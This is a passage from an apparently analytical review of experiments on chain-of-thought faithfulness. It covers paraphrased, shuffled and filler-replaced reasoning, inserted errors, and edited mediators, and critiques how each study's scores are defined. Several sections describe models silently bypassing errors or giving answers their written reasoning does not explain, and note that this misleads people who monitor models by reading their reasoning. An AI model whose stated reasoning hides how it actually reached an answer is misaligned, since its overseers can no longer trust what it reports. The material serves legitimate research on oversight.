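Suppose a model working on the pencil problem writes, "20 − 8 = 12, I think, but let me check the 8 against the question." Paraphrasing this as "20 − 8 = 12" keeps the arithmetic but removes the model's doubt and its plan to check the 8. By the earlier reliability calculation, this makes the step look more likely to be right than the model thought it was. If the model then checks less, it is responding sensibly to the changed text.

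On this view, a paraphrase that removes doubt makes a meaningful change, and a model should not be required to ignore it. GPT-5.1's check for logically equivalent steps would miss this change. It would be fairer to require the model to ignore rewording that keeps the doubts and plans as well as the mathematics.

Some evidence suggests that the doubts carry information. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted ten words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe" in the output of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the models above. The model used these words 182.5 times per response when it solved problems unaided and 8.8 times when it was also given the solution. They then trained the model on 800 correct responses of the second, more confident kind, and its score on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 54.8 to 20.2 percent.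 When they instead trained it on 800 correct responses written without the solution, it scored 51.0 percent.

The confident responses were also much shorter, so doubt wasn't the only difference. Kim and colleagues then tested doubt more directly by penalising the ten words during reinforcement learning, even in correct responses. Responses again became shorter and less accurate, though the drop was smaller. The value of doubt also depends on the task. A model has less to be unsure about when it repeatedly meets the same few problems, and on a chemistry dataset with only six main types of problem, training that removed doubt improved accuracy.

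Other work suggests that many expressions of doubt do nothing. *Oops, Wait* (2026) calls a "wait" a rethink if it comes before the right answer becomes likely, and a recall if it comes after. A recall usually introduces a double-check or a summary. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that sentences open with words like "wait" and "but" about equally often before and after a model settles on its answer. *DoubtLess* (2026) describes a method that halves the reasoning after the correct answer first appears but cuts the reasoning before it by only a fifth. Doubt words remain at least as frequent per thousand tokens, which suggests that a model can write much less without sounding more certain.

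Some doubts in a model's reasoning affect the result and others are habit, and a reader can't tell which from the words alone. A paraphraser that deletes "wait" as filler could remove a doubt that affects the result, even though not every "wait" marks real reconsideration.

### Putting the steps in another order

Some steps, like the final addition in the pencil chain, depend on earlier ones. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) shuffled the lines of finished chains, then added "Thus, the answer is" to make the model answer immediately. On competition mathematics, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 91.3 to 90.9 percent, and two other models did as well as before.

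On programming problems, shuffling lines lowered accuracy from 55.9 to 46.3 percent for OLMo-3.1-32B, from 50.3 to 43.4 percent for GPT-OSS-120B, and from 63.5 to 61.0 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1. These results contradict the paper's own summary, which states that shuffling reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point in every domain.

A finished chain usually states its answer, so a model can copy it even when the lines are shuffled. But GPT-OSS-120B could apparently also work out the answer from the rest of the chain. When Chen and colleagues masked every occurrence of the answer, the model still scored 73.3 percent with the lines in order and 71.3 percent with them shuffled. It also ignored a false answer inserted three times as often as the true one, at least when the lines were in order. These tests used completed chains, and a model that has to continue from a half-finished,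 shuffled chain might do much worse.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, want the opposite result. They give a model extra reward when shuffling the steps of its reasoning makes its answer less likely, arguing that the answer must then depend on the reasoning. Their score is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after the original reasoning, minus the same quantity averaged over several shuffled versions. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, solved 46.8 percent of problems from five unfamiliar puzzle sets when trained with this reward, compared with 41.8 percent when rewarded only for correct answers.

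The reward seems useful, but it is a poor definition of good reasoning. When a problem's steps are independent, a model can need all of them and still be right to ignore their order, yet it will score low. An experimenter who knows which steps depend on which can use a more exact criterion: the answer should stay the same under any reordering that keeps each step after the steps it depends on. Even when a shuffle breaks that order, the right answer doesn't change, so a model that still reaches it has done nothing wrong.

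Training on shuffled reasoning steps has had mixed results. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that shuffling harmed models learning from long chains of reasoning. *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025) reports average gains of 1.4 to 4.6 points on logic problems, perhaps because more of the steps in those problems can be reordered.

### Another language, or no words at all

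Translation is a more drastic paraphrase, and it can improve accuracy. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes replacing reasoning that models wrote in Swahili or Telugu with an English translation. Accuracy was usually higher with the translation. The change of language therefore affected the models, but it would be a mistake to remove that effect by making them do as badly with the English version as with the original. Models can also learn to reason well in languages other than English. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports little loss of performance in models trained to reason in German, French, Italian or Spanish.

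The most extreme edit replaces the model's reasoning with meaningless filler, such as rows of dots. Lanham and colleagues used this test in 2023. Filler has an effect of its own, because each extra token gives the model more computation before it answers. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.5, with its normal reasoning switched off, solved 28.7 percent of systems of equations without filler, 39.2 percent after writing 25 dots and 45.8 percent after counting to 25. Filler placed before the question didn't help.

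The kind of filler matters too. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), filler made of Fibonacci numbers slightly improved one model's multiplication, while lists of animals or fruits reduced its accuracy to almost zero. Filler never matched ordinary reasoning, so the words in that reasoning usually contribute something. But if a model still gives the same answer when filler replaces a step, it may have done that step without writing it down.

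### What should stay the same?

The model's answer is what should most clearly stay the same after any edit that preserves the problem and the information in the reasoning, including what the writer doubted. The proportion of correct continuations is a more informative measure than the five-out-of-eight criterion, which a model meets whether five or eight continuations are correct. Under that criterion, an edit could make the model's answers much less reliable and the model would still pass.

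It would be a mistake to require a model to write the same amount after its reasoning is reworded or padded. QwQ-32B wrote 44 percent less after its reasoning was paraphrased and was about as accurate, which is an improvement. Longer output still costs more money, though, and anyone able to insert irrelevant text into a model's reasoning could drive up that cost. A limit on added length would address this without penalising a model for being brief.

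Swapping two independent steps should not change a model's confidence, but garbled characters are a reason to distrust the text, and a model is right to check more carefully after seeing them. Confidence should match accuracy, yet the models harmed by paraphrasing expressed less doubt while making more mistakes. A monitor that estimates uncertainty from hedging and checking words, as the method in *SELFDOUBT* (2026) does, could therefore rate the paraphrased reasoning as more reliable when it had become less so.

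## Experiments that put errors into the model's reasoning

If an experimenter inserts "20 − 8 = 14" into the pencil chain, the right answer is still 22. But researchers testing whether a model relies on its chain of thought have usually looked for 24, the answer that follows from the error. This approach dates from 2023, when few people had checked whether models used their chains of thought at all.

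### The 2023 tests

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, edited chains that a chat assistant with 175 billion parameters had written for eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The chains were short, about four sentences on average. Besides replacing the reasoning with dots, they ran three tests:

- *Truncation*: they cut the chain after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer.
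- *Added mistake*: another language model rewrote one sentence so that it contained a mistake. The assistant then wrote the rest of the chain and answered.
- *Paraphrase*: a language model reworded the start of the chain, and the assistant carried on from there.

In the paraphrase test, a fall in accuracy would have suggested that the wording carried information a reader couldn't see. Accuracy hardly changed, though it changed more for the R1-Distill models in von Recum and colleagues' later experiment. In the other two tests, an unchanged answer was a bad sign, because an assistant that gives the same answer without the rest of its reasoning, or despite a mistake in it, may have settled on that answer before writing the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues call this post-hoc reasoning.

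The scores below are 0 if the answer never changed, wherever the edit fell, and rise towards 1 the more often it changed.

| Questions | Score, truncation | Score, added mistake | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
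| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The assistant relied most on its chain of thought for tasks it did badly on without one, and hardly at all for science questions it could already answer. But on LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer while barely improving accuracy.

Lanham and colleagues also checked how often models of different sizes changed their answer when they wrote a chain first. A 13-billion-parameter model did so more often than the 175-billion-parameter one on seven of the eight sets, and Lanham and colleagues concluded that more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most tasks. A simpler explanation is that more capable models can more often get the answer without the chain. The results on addition problems fit this explanation, since models of the same size relied more on the chain when the sums were harder. A commenter on *Measuring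 and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a post about the research, similarly suggested that task performance was a confounding variable.

Lanham and colleagues cautioned that no single test was conclusive and that post-hoc reasoning could still be faithful. The same post calls an unchanged answer after truncation only a "possible sign" of unfaithful reasoning. Others were quicker to infer unfaithfulness from an unchanged answer. A companion paper, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, calls unchanged answers "ignored reasoning". *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a test that replaces the whole chain with three dots and explicitly classifies the chain as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, remove one sentence at a time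 and also check whether the answer changes.

The added-mistake test can't support such a rule. The assistant writes the rest of its chain after the mistake and may correct the mistake there. The test records only the final answer, so a visible correction counts the same as ignoring the chain. Chance can distort the score in the other direction, because the assistant writes the remaining steps partly at random and its answer could change even without a mistake. This seems most likely on AQuA, where it was right only 43 percent of the time.

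### Visible and silent recovery

Yee and colleagues dealt with the first problem by reading the continuations. They checked by hand that each inserted error would lead to a wrong answer if the model followed it. They also sorted the recoveries by hand into visible repair and silent bypass, because they couldn't get a language model to do it accurately.

One of their experiments varied how obvious the error was. They raised a number in the chain either by 1 or by 101. In the pencil problem, that would be the difference between "13 left" and "113 left", and nobody who starts with 20 pencils and loses some can have 113. All three models recovered more often from the large errors, but in different ways:

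| Model | Visible repair, large errors compared with small | Silent bypass, large errors compared with small |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | More | Less |
| Claude 3 Opus | Slightly less | Much more |
| Llama 3 70B | Slightly more | Much more |

Yee and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms produce the two kinds of recovery, and write that whatever increased one kind decreased the other. This is true here of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although the kind that increased in one model decreased in the other. It is not true of Llama 3, where both kinds increased.

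A single checking process, rather than separate mechanisms, could also explain GPT-4's results if it corrected small discrepancies without comment and mentioned only the glaring ones. As errors grew, the model would mention some corrections it would otherwise have made silently, so the rate of silent recovery would fall because the rate of acknowledged recovery rose. This doesn't explain Claude 3 Opus, which became less likely to mention errors as they became more obvious. A high recovery rate on obvious errors would have misled someone monitoring that model, because few of those recoveries left any sign in the text.

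### One altered step and three outcomes

Jia and Mu applied the same distinction on a much larger scale. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B-IT, a nine-billion-parameter Google model without special training in long reasoning. They drew 11,390 questions from GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks that were hard for earlier language models, and kept the 7,691 that Gemma answered correctly in at least three steps. They then altered one step a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, deleted the steps after it, and had the model continue from there.

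On GSM8K, each edit changed a number or an operator. On the other two sets, each edit confidently asserted a wrong answer, ruled out the right one, reversed a conclusion, added a misleading analogy, or negated a fact. The table gives the error propagation rate for Gemma and two other models.

| Dataset | Gemma's accuracy before edits | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
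| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma followed errors more often on the sets that were harder for it. Errors propagated most often when the edit asserted a wrong answer (36.8 percent), and early edits did more damage than late ones (33.5 versus 22.5 percent).

On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, R1-Distill followed far fewer errors than Gemma and Llama did. Jia and Mu attribute this to its training in reasoning, but they put the errors in the numbered steps that R1-Distill wrote after it had finished reasoning. If the original reasoning was still in its context, R1-Distill could have copied the right result from there, which Gemma and Llama could not do.

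The BIG-Bench Hard figure for Gemma is probably too high. Two people labelled a sample of continuations. Among the 25 from BIG-Bench Hard in a random subset, they found error propagation in 6, while the automatic labels gave 11. In the cases Jia and Mu traced, the software had misread the model's answer, usually by picking up a stray letter "A". The order of the three datasets was the same with human labels, but the gap between MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard was smaller.

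### Task difficulty or type of edit?

The original comparison mixed two things, because GSM8K was both the easiest set and the only one with edits to numbers and operators. Jia and Mu therefore tried text edits on GSM8K and numerical edits on harder tasks, including the multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard. These are the rates of error propagation for Gemma:

| Edit | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
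|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

They then fitted a logistic regression to all 28,584 continuations, predicting error propagation from difficulty, type of edit and their interaction. Deviance measures how badly a regression fits the data. Difficulty accounted for 98.8 percent of the deviance the regression explained, and type of edit for 0.8 percent. Yet on multistep arithmetic, changing the type of edit raised propagation by 46 percentage points.

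The way Jia and Mu set up the regression explains most of this. It has four levels of difficulty, and multistep arithmetic is the only task at the top level, which they say contains only numerical edits. The regression therefore never compares the 64.5 percent with the 18.6 percent. It can attribute the jump only to difficulty or to a general effect of numerical edits, and the general effect is small because numerical edits did slightly less harm than text edits on several other tasks. On object counting, the rates were 16.2 percent for numerical edits and 24.2 percent for text edits.

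Multistep arithmetic also may not belong at the top of the difficulty scale. Judged by text edits, it looks easier than the BIG-Bench Hard average (18.6 against 40.9 percent). Jia and Mu refit the regression with the predictors in another order and with three levels of difficulty, and difficulty still explained about 97 percent. But reordering the predictors doesn't supply the missing comparison, and merging the levels groups multistep arithmetic with very different tasks.

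The 98.8 percent is also a share of only what the regression explains. A rough calculation from the published rates suggests that all the predictors together explain only about 11 percent of the total deviance. Whether a particular continuation goes wrong therefore depends mostly on other things, such as the individual question or the exact edit.

Jia and Mu describe the change from 3.9 to 64.5 percent as a sixteenfold rise within one type of edit. But the 3.9 percent comes mostly from swapped operators, which rarely caused errors. Swapping an operator without changing the result, as in "20 + 8 = 12", does no harm if the model continues from the 12. Errors from changed numbers propagated in 8.6 percent of cases on GSM8K. The 64.5 percent appears to come from changed numbers alone, so a fairer comparison would show a rise of about seven and a half times, which is still large. Difficulty probably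 matters a great deal, and an edit probably does the most damage when it alters something the task depends on and the model can't easily recompute.

Comparing subjects within MMLU gives better evidence for the effect of difficulty, because the format and the edits were the same for every subject. Propagation ranged from 7.5 percent in high-school psychology, where Gemma's accuracy was 93 percent, to 53.7 percent in a category called global facts. In college mathematics, where Gemma's accuracy was 36 percent, propagation was 52.2 percent.

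Luck may explain part of this range. A random guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time. If Gemma picked at random whenever it didn't know the answer, about 59 percent of its correct answers in college mathematics were guesses. Almost any edit, even a harmless one, could change a lucky answer. Jia and Mu found that continuations with wrong answers reused more of the inserted wording than those with silent bypass, which suggests that some of the wrong continuations built on the error. Running harmless edits on the same questions would show how many did.

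They also varied the size of the numerical errors, from adding 1 to doubling the number and adding 3, but this changed the propagation rate by less than four percentage points on either task. Yee and colleagues found that size mattered, but their large error was 101. Doubling 12 and adding 3 gives 27, which is wrong but not obviously absurd.

### Where the judge drew the line

It is fairly easy to tell whether a model followed an error, since the final answer is right or wrong. It is harder to tell whether the model silently bypassed the error or visibly repaired it. Jia and Mu first searched for words such as "wait" and "actually", but some inserted errors contained these words. They then had Claude Haiku judge the unclear cases, using the instructions that count a silent return to the right value as a correction.

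Under those instructions, 26.9 percent of Gemma's continuations counted as corrections. When the two human annotators labelled 500 continuations, they classed 86 of the 119 that carried the label "correction" as silent bypass. Jia and Mu also compared all four versions of the judge's instructions with the human labels:

| Judge's instructions | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Count a correction only under the strictest standard | 84.2% |
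| Original instructions | 63.0% |
| Focus on whether the model refers to the error | 48.7% |
| Count a bypass only under the strictest standard | 20.3% |

The true rate of visible repair is therefore probably well below 26.9 percent. This also weakens the claim that R1-Distill corrects itself more than Gemma, because Jia and Mu compared the two using the original instructions and checked only the Gemma results against human labels. The propagation rates are hardly affected, because the four versions disagreed only about continuations that had reached the right answer.

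### Half of outputs unfaithful?

Han and colleagues used RFEval to test twelve open-weight models trained to reason at length. RFEval has 7,186 items across seven tasks, with flawed arguments written by OpenAI's o3. Across the twelve models, 49.7 percent of outputs were unfaithful by their definition. Qwen3-32B had the highest share of faithful outputs, at 73.3 percent, compared with 27.5 percent for gpt-oss-120b and 26.1 percent for Magistral-Small. Faithfulness was lowest on code (24.2 percent) and mathematics (28.1 percent), and highest on legal decisions (70.2 percent).

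These results may partly reflect how the score is defined. A model passes if it follows the flawed argument, but fails if it names the flaw at once and returns to its original answer. A high score may therefore mean that a model is easy to mislead. Qwen3-32B could be more open about its reasoning than gpt-oss-120b, easier to mislead, or both, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

The definition creates only part of the problem. The most common failure was an inconsistency after the insertion, where the model changed position without saying what was wrong with the earlier text. This matters to anyone who oversees a model by reading its chain of thought. Failures of causal influence, which include immediate visible repair, were less common overall.

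Models also differed in where their text became inconsistent. The gpt-oss models and Magistral-Small often dropped the flawed argument as soon as they began writing, so a reader would see an odd paragraph followed by reasoning that may well support the answer. With the Qwen and R1 models, the inconsistency more often came later, between their new reasoning and the explanation or answer. This second pattern seems worse for oversight because the reasoning closest to the answer doesn't explain it, but both count equally as failures in the score.

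Han and colleagues also compared versions of the same model at different stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses, left the scores about the same or slightly lower. Adding reinforcement learning, which mainly rewards correct final answers, lowered them further.

| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.1% | 61.4% |
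| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

They suggest that the reward encourages right answers but does nothing to keep the reasoning consistent with them. This is plausible, but reinforcement learning might also have made the models better at rejecting bad arguments, which would lower their scores even if they named every flaw. The results by task partly support this second explanation. In mathematics, where a model can check an inserted step, MiMo scored 7.1 percent after both kinds of training and 33.5 percent after reinforcement learning alone. In legal decisions, where a flawed argument is harder to refute, it scored 85.8 percent after both and 77.9 percent after reinforcement learning alone. The comparison is loose because far fewer maths items qualified for the second model (57 percent, against 97 percent for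 the first). Counting followed errors, named errors and silent changes separately would largely settle which explanation is right.

### Which errors do the most harm?

Aravindan and Kejriwal compared five kinds of edit to partial solutions on 13 models, using 100 GSM8K problems for each kind.

| Edit to the partial solution | Average accuracy, original | Average accuracy, edited | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
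| Wrong result in a calculation | 96.4% | 78.4% | 58 points (Ministral 3B) |
| Result converted to another unit | 94.8% | 86.2% | 33 points (Ministral 3B) |
| False equation attributed to the problem's author | 96.4% | 93.5% | 17 points (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Steps missing | 95.2% | 93.0% | 15 points (Ministral 3B) |
| Irrelevant additions | 97.8% | 97.4% | 6 points (Ministral 3B) |

Wrong calculations reduced accuracy the most, almost entirely in smaller models. GPT-4o-mini fell from 98 to 73 percent. Given "42 + 14 = 54", it halved the 54 and answered 27 without mentioning the error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost no accuracy, and in one example Gemini's response identified a typo in the partial solution and gave the right figure. GPT-5.2, although a large model, fell from 99 to 92 percent.

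The other rows need careful interpretation. Converting 160 minutes to 9,600 seconds isn't an error, and "9,600 seconds" correctly answers a question that asks only how long a job takes. Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that many of their questions don't specify a unit, so some of the lost accuracy probably comes from right answers in an unexpected unit. However, GPT-4o-mini also answered 9,600 when a question asked for minutes.

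Irrelevant additions look harmless partly because the test was easy. In the published example, the padded text still contains the complete solution, including the answer. Ministral 3B scored 99 percent on these solutions without the padding, compared with 78 to 86 percent in the other four tests, which suggests that it often had little left to work out.

A false claim can also mislead a model that doesn't adopt it. In a problem about doing five more squats each day, the text gave the right result, 45, and added that the problem's author thought 40 + 5 was 4. Ministral 8B didn't use the 4, but it concluded that it had misread the question, so it made the daily increase grow by five and answered 60. Checking only for the inserted number would not have revealed this error.

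How often a model follows an inserted error depends on the set-up, so no single propagation rate describes a model by itself. Two of the studies tested Llama-3.1-8B on problems from the same dataset. In Jia and Mu's experiment, it followed 12.4 percent of the errors. In Aravindan and Kejriwal's, its accuracy fell from 96 to 61 percent after a wrong calculation, a loss of more than a third of its correct answers. Jia and Mu altered the model's own solution and mostly changed operators, whereas Aravindan and Kejriwal supplied a partial solution, asked the model to finish it, and changed results. A request to finish a given solution could make a model more likely to follow the errors in it.

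### Eleven frontier models

Saffarini (2026), in *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, tested eleven closed Anthropic and OpenAI models, ranging from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 30 problems. Each problem had four versions, in which the chain of thought contained an arithmetic error, a reversed piece of logic, a swapped fact or a missing step. The model saw the altered chain and had to give two answers, one that followed it and one worked out from scratch.

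Saffarini scored 56.1 percent of the 1,320 trials as faithful. The newest large models scored 67 to 69 percent, older ones 50 to 59 percent, and the smallest 35 to 42 percent. These results do not necessarily contradict Lanham and colleagues, who found less reliance in larger models, because the two tests measured different things. Saffarini told the models to follow the altered reasoning. A newer model may score higher because it follows instructions better, so its score is weak evidence of whether it relies on its own chain of thought when nobody tells it to.

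Saffarini also asked the models whether an altered chain contained an error. They detected it in 4.1 percent of cases with a hint and 1.5 percent without one. Those rates are surprisingly low compared with Aravindan and Kejriwal's results, where several recent models recovered from nearly every wrong calculation. Presentation matters, since detection rose above 95 percent when Saffarini used a template with numbered steps. He regards the high figure as an artefact, because the template reduced the task to spotting a piece of text. The size of the difference is also a reason to doubt that the low rates reflect a general inability to find errors. A model can also recalculate a result correctly while solving a problem, yet fail to object when asked to review the text.

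### Errors that models make themselves

In all these experiments, someone other than the model chose the errors. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for silent corrections in chains that nobody had edited. In one example, Raj has eaten 70 bananas and has twice as many left. GPT-4o called the remaining number y and wrote y = 2 × y, which is true only if y is zero. A later step used y = 2 × 70 = 140 without mentioning the earlier equation, and the model reached the right answer.

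They collected correct responses from five models that don't reason at length, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the steps for mistakes that the model later fixed without saying so. Such corrections were rare:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU, maths and physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.04% | 1.97% | 0.94% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12% | 2.07% | 2.14% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.01% | 1.85% | 1.12% |
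| GPT-4o | 0.08% | 1.14% | 0.70% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.00% | 0.44% | 0.22% |

The rates of silent bypass for inserted and natural errors can't be compared directly because they have different denominators. Jia and Mu put an error into every chain and counted silent bypass in 94.5 percent of Gemma's continuations on GSM8K. Arcuschin and colleagues measured it as a share of all correct responses, most of which presumably contained no error to correct. If a model makes a slip in 20 of 1,000 chains and silently bypasses 10 of them, silent bypass appears in only 1 percent of chains, although the model bypasses half of its slips. The higher percentage in Jia and Mu's experiment therefore doesn't show that silent bypass is mostly a product of editing. To compare natural and inserted errors properly, researchers would need to know how often the model made a slip, including in responses that ended with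 a wrong answer.

Arcuschin and colleagues think memorization explains the silent corrections they found. The models had probably seen many of these problems during training, so a model could write a faulty step and still produce the answer it had memorized. Silent corrections didn't appear in early tests on programming problems that the models couldn't have seen. The researchers also warn that their method misses some errors, so the rates are lower bounds. Memorization could also affect the editing studies. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so some of Gemma's silent bypasses may be memorized answers.

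Inserted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones. When a model has just worked out that 12 pencils are left, an inserted 14 conflicts with what it would have written. If the model wrote 14 itself, whatever made that number seem right may still affect it when it checks. If so, editing experiments would overstate how well models recover from their own mistakes. But Yee and colleagues examined a sample of natural errors in school maths problems and found errors and recoveries much like those in their experiments.

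### What an unchanged answer can show

If a model still answers 22 after someone inserts "20 − 8 = 14", then the inserted line did not determine the answer in that run. That rules out the simplest kind of reliance, in which the model accepts every line it has written. It doesn't tell us why the answer stayed the same, and the possible reasons have very different implications:

| Why the answer is still 22 | How an experimenter could check |
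|---|---|
| The model corrected the error in writing | Read the continuation |
| It recalculated the result without saying so | Remove the numbers it would need and see whether it now fails |
| It remembered the answer to a familiar problem | Use new numbers |
| It could solve the problem without any reasoning | Ask for the answer with no chain of thought |
| It took the result from another line of the chain | Change or delete that line as well |

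Only the fourth reason is close to what people usually mean when they say a model ignores its reasoning, and even then the chain might accurately describe how the model solved the problem. In the second and fifth cases, the model may depend heavily on the rest of its chain. The checks can overlap, because a model that remembers an answer will usually give it without a chain too.

A changed answer is easier to interpret, provided it is the one the error leads to. An answer of 24 after "14 left" is good evidence that the model used the 14. An answer of 19 might only mean that the edit disrupted the model, or that its first answer was right by chance. Lanham and colleagues counted any change, and Jia and Mu counted nearly any wrong answer as error propagation. For arithmetic, a program can calculate in advance which wrong answer should follow from each error, so experimenters could report that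 answer separately from all others.

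## Experiments with edits the model is meant to obey

Unlike an inserted mistake, a teacher's change to a grading rubric is meant to take effect, even if the model would have graded the student differently. Somov and colleagues tested whether models obey such edits.

### Four tasks with one correct consequence per edit

In each task, a fixed rule turns a mediator into the answer.

| Task | Mediator | Typical edit | Answer |
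|---|---|---|---|
| Grade a chemistry answer (RiceChem) | Checklist of 6 to 8 true-or-false items | Flip an item | Number of items marked true |
| Check a claim (AVeriTeC) | Yes-or-no answers to 1 to 7 questions | Flip an answer | Supported or refuted |
| Check a statement against a table (TabFact) | A formal query | Swap a column or operator | True or false |
| Predict what a program returns (CRUXEval) | Record of each variable's value, line by line | Change a value | The returned value |

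Somov and colleagues had twelve open-weight models, with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, each write a mediator and an answer. They then edited the mediator, adding an error if it was right and replacing it with the correct one if it was wrong. They put the edited mediator at the start of the model's response, followed by words such as "Final grade:", and the model, which could still see the original question, wrote only the answer. In the standard prompt, they didn't tell the model that the mediator might have been edited, and the model had no room to object in writing.

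In one example, Qwen3-8B marked seven checklist items true and gave a grade of 7. After the researchers changed one item to false, it gave a 6, as it should. In another, the model marked four items true but gave a 6, the grade the paper describes that checklist as supporting. With the corrected checklist, where two items were true, it gave a 2.

The main scores measure whether the answer follows from the mediator. F_ID is the share of cases where it does before the edit, F_OOD is the share where it does afterwards, and F_Strong is the share where it does both times. The gap is F_ID minus F_Strong. Here are four invented cases:

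| Student | Before: items true, grade given | After: items true, grade given | Consistent both times? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, grade 7 | 6, grade 6 | Yes |
| B | 5, grade 5 | 4, grade 5 | No |
| C | 6, grade 6 | 7, grade 7 | Yes |
| D | 4, grade 5 | 3, grade 3 | No |

F_ID and F_OOD are both 75 percent, F_Strong is 50 percent, and the gap is 25 points. So the gap can be large even when the model is as consistent after the edits as before them.

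### How often the models obeyed

Somov and colleagues report average gaps of about 18 to 23 points on three of the four tasks, but their averages seem to leave out the largest model. The averages in the table use the published results for all twelve models, and each column is rounded separately.

| Task | Consistent before (F_ID) | Consistent after (F_OOD) | Both (F_Strong) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
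| Grading | 63% | 58% | 46% | 18 points |
| Claims | 70% | 55% | 46% | 24 points |
| Tables | 29% | 48% | 22% | 7 points |
| Code | 46% | 30% | 23% | 24 points |

The gap overstates disobedience because it can never be negative. A model that miscounts 30 percent of checklists at random, edited or not, would be consistent in 70 percent of cases before the edit, 70 percent after it and 49 percent both before and after, a gap of 21 points. Comparing the first two columns is fairer. On grading, consistency fell by only about 5 points, and on tables it rose, probably because the models often wrote faulty queries of their own.

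The drops on claims and code are harder to dismiss. The most extreme was for Qwen3-235B on code, where F_ID was 0.74 and F_Strong was 0.16.

Most models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. The opposite would be better for a teacher who wants to fix a model's mistakes. But the two kinds of edit were tested on different questions. Corrections apply only where the model got the mediator wrong, so those questions are probably harder, and the last step may be harder too. Editing the same mediators in both directions would show whether the direction of the edit matters.

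### What prompts, tools and training changed

Somov and colleagues tried two stronger prompts. The first warned that someone might have altered the mediator and told the model to prioritize it over the original context. The second called the mediator "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". They conclude that prompting has limited effects, which is true on average, but the effects varied widely. On claims, the strongest prompt raised Qwen3-32B's consistency after edits from 60 to 84 percent but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 41 to 28 percent.

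With the same prompt, Qwen3-32B's ordinary accuracy on claims also fell, from 72 to 58 percent. One likely reason is that a model told to trust the checklist will also follow it when the model itself has filled it in wrongly.

An external tool had a much larger effect. The model passed the mediator to a program, which applied the fixed rule and returned the answer. This reduced the gap to below 3 points in most cases, although Gemma-2 2B still had a 26-point gap on grading. Somov and colleagues infer that much of the original gap arose because the models had difficulty applying the rule. That is plausible for adding up a checklist, but the tool also leaves the model little to do except copy the text it has just been given, so using it would also hide a tendency to ignore edits.

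Average accuracy with the tool fell from 40 to 30 percent on code and from 49 to 28 percent on tables, and barely changed on grading. Some models may have called the tool incorrectly. The program also computes exactly what a wrong mediator implies, while a model working alone can work around its own error without saying so.

Finally, Somov and colleagues trained two models with direct preference optimisation, which makes one response more likely and another less likely. The preferred response followed the edited mediator, and the rejected one kept the original answer.

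| Task | Qwen3-8B, F_Strong | Qwen3-8B, accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B, F_Strong | Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | 52 → 73% | 30 → 30% | 27 → 29% | 17 → 34% |
| Claims | 31 → 29% | 63 → 92% | 26 → 29% | 72 → 71% |
| Tables | 19 → 26% | 46 → 79% | 17 → 18% | 46 → 76% |
| Code | 30 → 37% | 46 → 59% | 22 → 34% | 24 → 49% |

The training clearly improved obedience for Qwen3-8B on grading. Llama's gain on code is uncertain because its score varied widely across three training runs. Elsewhere the models mostly became more accurate without becoming much more obedient. On claims, Qwen3-8B learned to agree with its own checklists more often, but not to accept changes to them. Its consistency before edits rose to 93 percent while F_Strong stayed at 29 percent, so the gap between them grew from 41 to 64 points.

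### Is ignoring a false record a failure?

One of the code examples is a function that adds 1 to x, calls the result y, and returns y × 2. For x = 3, y is 4 and the function returns 8. The researchers change the record to y = 7 and count 14 as the faithful answer.

Under the standard prompt, the correct answer is the value the function returns, which is 8 regardless of what anyone writes in the record. A model that answers 8 has checked a false statement against the code and rejected it. In the grading task, by contrast, the prompt defines the grade as the number of items marked true, and the teacher judges whether a student has explained something well enough. The prompts for claims and tables also define the answer in terms of the mediator.

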